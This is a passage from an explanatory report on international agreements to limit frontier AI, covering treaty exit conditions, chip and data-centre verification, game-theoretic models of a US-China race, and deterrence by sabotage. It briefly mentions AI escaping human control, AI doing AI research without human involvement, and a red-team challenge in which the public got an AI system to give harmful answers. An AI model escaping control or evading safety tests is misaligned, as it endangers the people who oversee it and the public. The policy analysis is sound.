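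A government would give up much less by joining than it would by joining MIRI's agreement. It would have to open its data centres, and in return it would learn what was happening in other countries' centres and get some help against theft. A state that stayed out would miss those benefits, but without export controls or sanctions it could otherwise carry on as before.

The agency could start small. The blog RCN America DC (2025) describes a plan by a Dr Robinson for a UN-backed body with about 70 staff. The body would follow an agreement between the United States and China, possibly by 2028, on AI in nuclear command systems. Robinson wants its board to balance the main AI powers, middle-ranking states and the Global South.

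This approach has some precedent, since governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT. But the NPT later gave inspectors a clear rule to check. An AI agency would have to write its own standards while the technology was changing, and a company could build superintelligence without breaking any of them. The agency could help governments prepare for a limit, but they would still need to agree on one.

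### How should a limit end?

MIRI's agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might need to last for decades. They suggest that governments could lift the limits after researchers had spent years reliably solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored AI project.

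*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the most careful study of the question. It examined arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that specified what would have to happen for its work to be finished. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke separates four objectives for a condition that would relax the limit. It should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether AI has actually become safe to develop. Governments should be able to verify that the world has met it. It should leave them enough sovereignty that they don't feel driven to cheat, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, and rates seven options:

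| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
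| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The most accurate condition is hard to write down. Finke gives the example of a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the original test would have relaxed its limit too early. Counting incidents has a different flaw, because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

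Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built major AI data centre took to construct. Finke worries that a state outside the agreement might catch up and that members would then need to respond quickly.

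Finke's short notice period protects a member that has good reason to leave, while MIRI's long one gives everyone else time to disarm the member that is leaving. MIRI's approach would make more sense if nearly every capable state had joined, and in that case Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether.

The proposals also differ in what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could keep the limit in place indefinitely by refusing to raise it. Under Finke's plan, the limit would lapse if the parties agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension. New START shows the danger of Finke's approach, since it expired even though Putin and Trump had both spoken favourably of keeping its limits for another year.

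A known expiry date could also produce the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to end would use the time to prepare. They could accumulate chips and better methods, then train far larger models within weeks. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke proposes, would make the jump smaller, and a cap on chip production like MIRI's would also help. A safer design would probably keep the limit in force by default and schedule regular votes on modest increases. Governments would give up more sovereignty than under Finke's plan, and a permanent veto could still block every increase.

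### Would other states accept two classes?

An AI treaty that divided its members into two classes, as the NPT does, would let the United States and China build superintelligence and forbid everyone else to. Other governments would have less reason to sign than they had in 1968. If superintelligence gave its owner lasting dominance, they would have agreed to their own subordination. They would also be in danger if it escaped human control, even though they had not built it.

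MIRI's ban would apply to everyone, so it would avoid that version of the problem. But it would preserve the current ranking. American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they had already trained, while companies elsewhere could not train models to match them. No party would have a right to use another's models. Members would need the consent of both the United States and China to transfer chipmaking equipment, even to each other. The NPT at least promises all its members the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear technology.

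Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to win over nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where that fails. Some middle powers could bargain for more. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. These countries have more leverage than most non-nuclear states had in 1968, and could reasonably demand seats on the council. MIRI's draft allows new members only if the existing ones agree.

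Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. It is a special case because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors work there under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Countries without such leverage would probably ask for guaranteed access to the best permitted models and for protection from attack as long as they obeyed the rules. Iran's experience makes the demand for protection more pressing, even though Iran had not kept all of its obligations. These countries would also be wise to insist on a say over renewal, a source of leverage that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up in 1995.

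### Power, lost benefits and free inquiry

A treaty that gathers the world's AI chips into monitored buildings and keeps lists of researchers would give governments dangerous new powers. Scher and colleagues accept this, and suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty, a group of one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strongest for readers who think a company could control such a system. MIRI doubts that anyone could with present methods, so it argues for a treaty mainly because of the risk of extinction. Neither argument would reassure dissidents in China, where the government would have another reason to monitor scientists.

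The objection that a treaty would sacrifice AI's benefits is harder to answer. The draft protects existing models and allows research on specific uses such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But it would stop improvements to general-purpose models, which now account for much of AI's usefulness in science and software. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. A government that thought the risk was far lower, or expected new AI to save many lives, could reasonably disagree.

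The research ban would also make some teaching and publishing illegal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They argue that if algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be more intrusive.

Their closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

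Cryptography is a more worrying comparison. The United States restricted the export of strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but the methods spread around the world anyway. Secrecy worked better for nuclear weapons partly because a builder also needed uranium or plutonium. An AI researcher might need only a few chips to test a forbidden idea.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments with recombinant DNA. The biologists had raised the alarm themselves, and regulators eased the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. AI researchers would be more likely to accept a ban if their own field had raised the alarm and there were a credible way for the ban to end.

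## Could rivals verify limits on AI?

In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union, which had until then refused inspections, would accept some under a ban on all nuclear tests. He would allow two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

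The dispute arose because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. But seismology could not determine the right number of visits. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and that one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14% chance of finding it with seven visits and a 6% chance with three. These percentages don't show whether 14% is enough to deter cheating, or whether the higher chance is worth the extra spying that four more visits might allow. Daley describes both seven and three as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

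The State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* reports that the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov rejected any scientific basis for the number of inspections. He said that national instruments could already identify every test, then read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that offered two or three inspections anyway. American officials disagreed among themselves, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In March 1963 an article in The Harvard Crimson argued that the positions were closer than they sounded, because the United States, by asking for only seven inspections, had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few, and the Soviet Union, by offering three, had tacitly admitted that a few inspectors would do it no harm.

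Better seismographs would have left fewer disputed tremors, but governments would still have had to decide how much doubt to accept. The same is true of verification for AI, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), by Coe and Vaynman, who also developed the collusion theory of the NPT, explains why such disputes are common. As Daley summarises the argument, inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can tolerate, they cannot make a deal, even if both would rather stop competing.

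AI makes this trade-off severe. Inspectors who could read everything on a data centre's chips could answer most questions about its work, but they could also steal the model by copying its weights. An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets, much as it could use the information Iran is now reluctant to give inspectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk. They draw on Mauricio Baker's 2023 history of nuclear verification, which also describes how hosts accompanied foreign inspectors throughout their visits.

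Much of the research on AI verification tries to let inspectors check compliance without seeing secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal them. Daley is less hopeful because he thinks better AI tools would help inspectors spot violations but also help them infer secrets from the same data. The inspected government might then restrict access, and opponents of the treaty in the other country could use the remaining doubt about compliance to demand more access.

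### Counting chips and finding buildings

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computations took place as reported, that they complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale computing, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors did worst, so doing the other three well would not help much.

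Chip tracking aims to keep new AI chips out of hidden data centres. Manufacturers would register each chip, and inspectors would follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Inspectors could later check random samples to confirm who had the chips and where. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this technically feasible today because the supply chain is concentrated. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could halt production there. This assessment does not cover legal obstacles, commercial resistance, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

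Export controls could provide early practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines how the United States could confirm where exported chips are, who has them and how they are used. One method is a live video tour of a data centre in which a remote auditor directs the staff. The paper rates this as relatively established but relatively invasive.

Tracking is much less effective for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, but roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

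Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found only on much bigger buildings. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less.

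| Size of site | Power use | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | No direct estimate |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

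Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and foreign analysts would need the power company's cooperation to see the records.

Whether these methods are good enough depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the highest limit but only three days to reach the lowest, MIRI's. Satellites could therefore provide much of the verification under a high cap. Under MIRI's cap, even a site with 1,000 H100s could break the ban, and satellite analysts might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be hard to conceal.

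Once a government has declared a site, inspection is fairly straightforward. Inspectors can compare the chips with the register, check the building for undeclared rooms during construction, and leave tamper-evident cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Inspectors also cannot tell from a visit what the chips are computing.

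### Checking what the chips did

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat small parts of it. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this method, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain how it could protect secrets. Combined, their proposals would work roughly like this:

1. The developer saves its code, its data and copies of the model from different points in training. It gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each, a short string that lets them confirm later that nobody has changed the contents, without revealing what they are.
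2. Inspectors choose segments of the run at random.
3. Computers in a neutral data centre, which both sides have helped to build and secure, repeat those segments and compare the results with the saved copies.
4. The inspectors learn whether the results match, but the model and the data stay inside.

Random checks are much better at finding large violations than small ones. If 1% of the segments were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 26%.

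Rerunning segments would not reveal an undeclared training run. To detect one, inspectors could install power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total computation, then check whether the declared work accounted for it. They could also record the data that moves between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler place to record, the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Recording there would produce raw evidence for later checks, but only at sites inspectors already know about.

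These methods are still at the prototype stage. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors lack complete tests for spotting results that a developer never computed, and that small undeclared jobs could go unnoticed within the sensors' margins of error. The engineering firm Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for repeating computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. It adds that a startup, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting this work, and one rack is a very small test for a system that would have to cover data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

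Monitoring built into the chips could give inspectors the clearest view. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could sign a record of the code and data that produced each model, and inspectors could check the signatures. A related technology, confidential computing, lets two parties run a test on their combined data without showing each other the data. Some leading chips already have it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

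Researchers disagree about how much governments could rely on these features. Harack and colleagues think existing chips might allow verification to start quickly. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology. Engineers usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Baker's caution seems the better guide for a treaty, because the attacker could be a rival government that controls the chips' designer.

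Interviews and whistleblower programmes would require no new technology. Inspectors could meet employees regularly and in private, ask them a narrow set of agreed questions, and offer anonymity and rewards to anyone who reported a violation. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. But a large staff does not guarantee that violations will be exposed, since the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years. Automation could also leave fewer witnesses. National intelligence agencies would provide some of the missing information, as they often have for the IAEA.

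### How much does a second method help?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concludes that many verification methods are incomplete alone but could work well together. A hypothetical example shows how combining imperfect checks raises the chance of detection. Suppose a government builds a hidden site and needs two years to reach a forbidden capability, while inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the site each year. The chance that they miss it both years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so they have a 51% chance of finding it in time.

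A second, independent method with the same yearly chance would raise the figure to 76%. If the government needed only one year, the figure with two methods would fall back to 51%. The table also covers a third method and a four-month breakout.

| Time needed for breakout | One method | Two methods | Three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 51% | 76% | 88% |
| One year | 30% | 51% | 66% |
| Four months | 11% | 21% | 30% |

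Finding the site is useful only if other governments still have time to respond. If they needed six months to agree on sanctions or shut the site down, inspectors would have to find it within the first 18 months of a two-year breakout. Inspectors using one method would have a 41% chance of doing so. Even a short delay could matter, because American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate Finke cites.

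The example also assumes that the methods fail independently, which is often untrue. Satellites and electricity records both become less useful as a site gets smaller, so a site that escapes one will often escape the other. An employee can report a violation at a site of any size, so a whistleblower programme would complement satellites better than a second kind of sensor would.

The arithmetic also does not show what chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. At 51%, cheating is worthwhile if success would benefit the government slightly more than discovery would harm it. At 76%, the benefit would have to be about three times the harm. Either figure might protect a treaty on a weapon of modest value, but a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might take the risk even at 88%.

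### What remains hardest to check

Small-scale research on algorithms is probably the hardest activity to verify. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Verifying much smaller projects would mean intruding on small clusters and even home computers, and methods based on samples and estimates could not distinguish small violations from ordinary error. This is a serious problem for the research ban in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues make verification central to the agreement because they expect its parties to distrust each other, but evidence of forbidden research would have to come mainly from people and intelligence agencies.

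Existing chips would be the greatest worry when an agreement began. If tracking worked from then on, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and inspectors would only have to find those already there. So uncertainty would be greatest in the first years, when the parties had the least reason to trust each other. Old chips would gradually wear out, but better algorithms would let each surviving chip do more.

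Inspectors would find it difficult to establish the purpose of a computation, even at a site they can visit. Power use can suggest whether chips are training a model or running one for customers, but similar training runs could produce a medical assistant or a tool for attacking computer networks. A treaty would therefore have to limit something measurable, such as the amount of computation or a model's score on a safety test, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture the danger. They suggest that inspectors with ambiguous evidence could first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely or demand a temporary shutdown.

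Secrecy makes limits on military uses of AI even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could verify compliance with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort.

### Building the system while AI improves

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres. They think governments could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design them and then replace much of the hardware in use.

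Those estimates date from July 2025, and the serious effort they assume has hardly begun. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support the necessary work. Their open letter, quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, says that "today, the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one of the main hardware proposals, and expected another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025. In November 2026 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, still described the available methods as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing.

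If governments started in January 2027 and needed the full five years, the system would be ready in 2032. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a given capability would by then need 1/100,000 as much computation, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take one. With a threefold gain each year, it would take about 400 chips, still far too few for satellites to find reliably. Harack and colleagues assumed rapid progress of this kind and designed their methods to work at small data centres too, but inspectors would have far more sites to cover.

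Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a given level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others could build similar systems. This is a much more limited task than enforcing MIRI's ban.

Governments could begin with chip registers, inspections and whistleblower programmes while engineers tested the rest of the verification system. Daley considers an agreement that would suit such a start. Under it, the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but would not cap them. An undetected run would do less damage to that agreement than to a ban, because neither country would have stopped developing AI.

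## Would the United States and China gain by holding back?

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but the government must still decide whether its own restraint is worthwhile. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to analyze that decision. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the contest continues

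Suppose the United States and China each choose every year whether to hold back on AI or race. Each gets a payoff of R if both hold back, and a lower payoff, P, if both race, because racing is expensive and dangerous. If only one races, it gets the highest payoff, T, and the one that holds back gets the lowest. In any single year, racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

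Repetition can change the result. Each government could hold back for as long as the other does, and race for good if the other ever cheats. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back for good is then worth R/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*), which is one very good year followed by a permanent race. Restraint lasts if

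*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose that in each round a country gets 5 if it cheats while its rival holds back (T), 3 if both hold back (R), and 1 if neither does (P). If cheating once ends cooperation for good, holding back is worth at least as much as cheating when a payoff in the next round counts for at least 0.5 times the same payoff now. At a weight of 0.9, holding back is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14. Similar reasoning applied to the missile treaties of the Cold War, because a superpower that cheated would have faced a renewed arms race against a rival still able to run one.

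### When winning ends the contest

If racing ahead gave one country lasting dominance, its rival could not punish it afterwards, so the threat of a permanent race would not deter it. A government would instead compare the total value of restraint with the uncertain outcome of racing.

Suppose that restraint is worth 30 in total, as above, that victory is worth 60, and that a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, is worth −60. Suppose also that a country racing alone wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which has probability *q*. Racing is then worth 60(1 − *q*) − 60*q*, or 60 − 120*q*, which is more than 30 only if the chance of catastrophe is under 25%. A government that put the chance at 10% would race, and one that put it at 40% would hold back, even if they agreed about everything else.

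Beliefs about the size of the prize matter as much:

| Value of victory | Value of catastrophe | Racing pays if the chance of catastrophe is under |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −60 | 10% |
| 60 | −60 | 25% |
| 120 | −60 | 50% |
| 60 | −600 | 4.5% |

These thresholds assume that the rival holds back. If the rival is racing anyway, a country can't avoid the danger by staying out. Suppose a country gets 0 if its rival wins without a catastrophe, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. At a 25% risk of catastrophe, letting the rival race alone is worth −15, while joining is worth 7.5 if the risk stays the same. Staying out would be the better choice only if joining raised the risk above 50%.

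*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result with a more general model. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*, and if either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, less than half, of finishing first.

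Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. If that is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, which has two stable outcomes: both hold back or both accelerate.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so that accelerating alone adds 20. If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 30, the country gets 60 when both hold back and 50 when it accelerates alone. But if its rival accelerates, it gets 10 by holding back and 30 by accelerating too. It should hold back only if it is confident that its rival will too, and verification could give it that confidence. If the danger lowers its payoff by only 10, it gets 70 by accelerating alone, so it would accelerate even if inspectors proved that its rival was holding back.

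Restraint also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. In a second version of the model, AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries get smaller returns from ordinary progress. If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10 and the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the country would hold back if doing so paid at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance were 50%, holding back would have to pay at least 10 more. Governments would therefore find restraint easiest while AGI still looked distant, when they would also see the least need for it.

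### Promises when power is shifting

A government may have reason to fear its rival's success even if the rival means no harm. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength, because nobody will later be able to hold it to the promise. International relations scholars call this a commitment problem.

Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth and influence equally, and one will soon be strong enough to take 90. If the weaker state attacks now, it has an even chance of getting everything, but each side would lose 20 units in the war. Attacking is worth 30 to it on average, which is less than the 50 it has today but more than the 10 it can expect if it waits. The rising state would also rather keep the equal division than fight. They may go to war anyway, because the rising state cannot prove that it will still accept 50 once it could take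 90.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They write that an American assurance to use it only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia. Nuclear history offers precedents for attacking a rival before it grows too strong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

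A limit on AI could avoid the problem if it stopped both countries well short of a decisive capability, since neither would then have to trust the other with overwhelming power. But they would have to agree on it before either expected to win within months.

### How much should rivals know about each other?

Inspectors and spies would tell each government something about how advanced its rival was. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

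In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its level of precaution, so a winner with a precaution level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

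Their formulas give the following chances of disaster. In the first three rows, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. In the last row, capability matters twice as much.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
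| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, full enmity, capability matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to drop precautions to stay ahead. In a race like the one in the first row, a leader ahead by a fifth of the possible range of capability would take only a fifth of the possible precautions, leaving an 80% chance of disaster.

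Less enmity between teams also lowers the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Having fewer teams usually lowers the danger too.

This is not an argument against inspections, because the teams in the model are already racing and have no agreement to check. Learning that a rival is observing a limit can make restraint safer, as it does in the RAND coordination game, but learning that the rival is only a month behind can tempt the country in the lead to take risks. Inspectors would do the most good if they reported whether a country had complied without revealing how advanced its AI was.

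### Restraint by threat

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would stop voluntarily, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject an American attempt to win outright with a new Manhattan Project, because satellites could easily find the site, a large share of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would respond before the project succeeded.

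Their alternative, deterring such a bid by threatening sabotage, is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals have reason to stop a superintelligence project whether its owner would lose control of it or use it to dominate them, and a government that expects them to do so has less reason to start. States could escalate in steps:

1. They spy on developers' communications, staff and facilities.
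2. They steal model weights, secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. They attack those sites with missiles or other weapons.
5. They attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

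MAIM is named after the pattern of mutual assured destruction, in which a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to strike first, before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. Each government would have to explain in advance what it would attack and how it would escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to missiles. They recommend inspections as well, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

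They think the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year.

The threat of sabotage would deter a country only if it made racing worth less than restraint. In the earlier example, where victory is worth 60 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing alone is worth 48, compared with 30 for restraint. If successful sabotage would leave the racing country with 10, about a 47% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. If the country valued victory at 600, the chance would have to be about 96%.

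### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Governments would first have to see what their rivals were doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Spies could also miss a breakthrough that came quickly, and they would have at least a dozen American laboratories to watch.

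A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack, or it might miss a real attempt. Arnold adds that the spying itself could raise tensions, since a spy who can monitor a rival's project can also steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed steps would reduce them. That is a fair answer to anyone who would leave the race alone. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM is circular. Rivals are supposed to accept inspections because they fear sabotage, but nobody can threaten sabotage convincingly without the information that inspections would provide.

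Critics also doubt that MAIM has a usable red line, a threshold that would trigger an attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. MIRI argues that fully automated AI research is too late a threshold and that countries would approach it gradually. Each new model would do a little more of the research, so no single step would seem to justify an attack.

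Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene. They also think a vague threshold can deter rivals. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. The comparison only partly works, because everyone would notice a blackout across the United States, while a laboratory that automated its research might appear from outside to be making ordinary progress.

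Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined country. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can restart from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but could not halt them.

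Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a country that stopped voluntarily would lose its project, just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the country to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but it makes MAIM more a way of delaying superintelligence than of preventing it.

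The most serious objection is that the threat could itself start a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Each side would still watch the other's progress with near paranoia, and a misreading could lead to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think an unregulated race is more likely to lead to one. They argue that small early steps, such as limited sabotage, would show a rival that it was approaching a limit. But the rival could also take them as the start of a larger attack.

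Sabotage would be harder still if computing were spread across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading projects currently need data centres too large and hot to hide, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They are right for now, but the threat of attack would give both countries a reason to disperse their chips, and better algorithms would make dispersal easier. MIRI therefore prefers to draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large numbers.

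Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress and prepare its society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. He also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that a first strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems and infrastructure more resilient. These measures would make an attack less tempting, but hidden and dispersed chips would be harder for inspectors to count if the two countries later agreed on limits.

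### How the two governments describe the stakes

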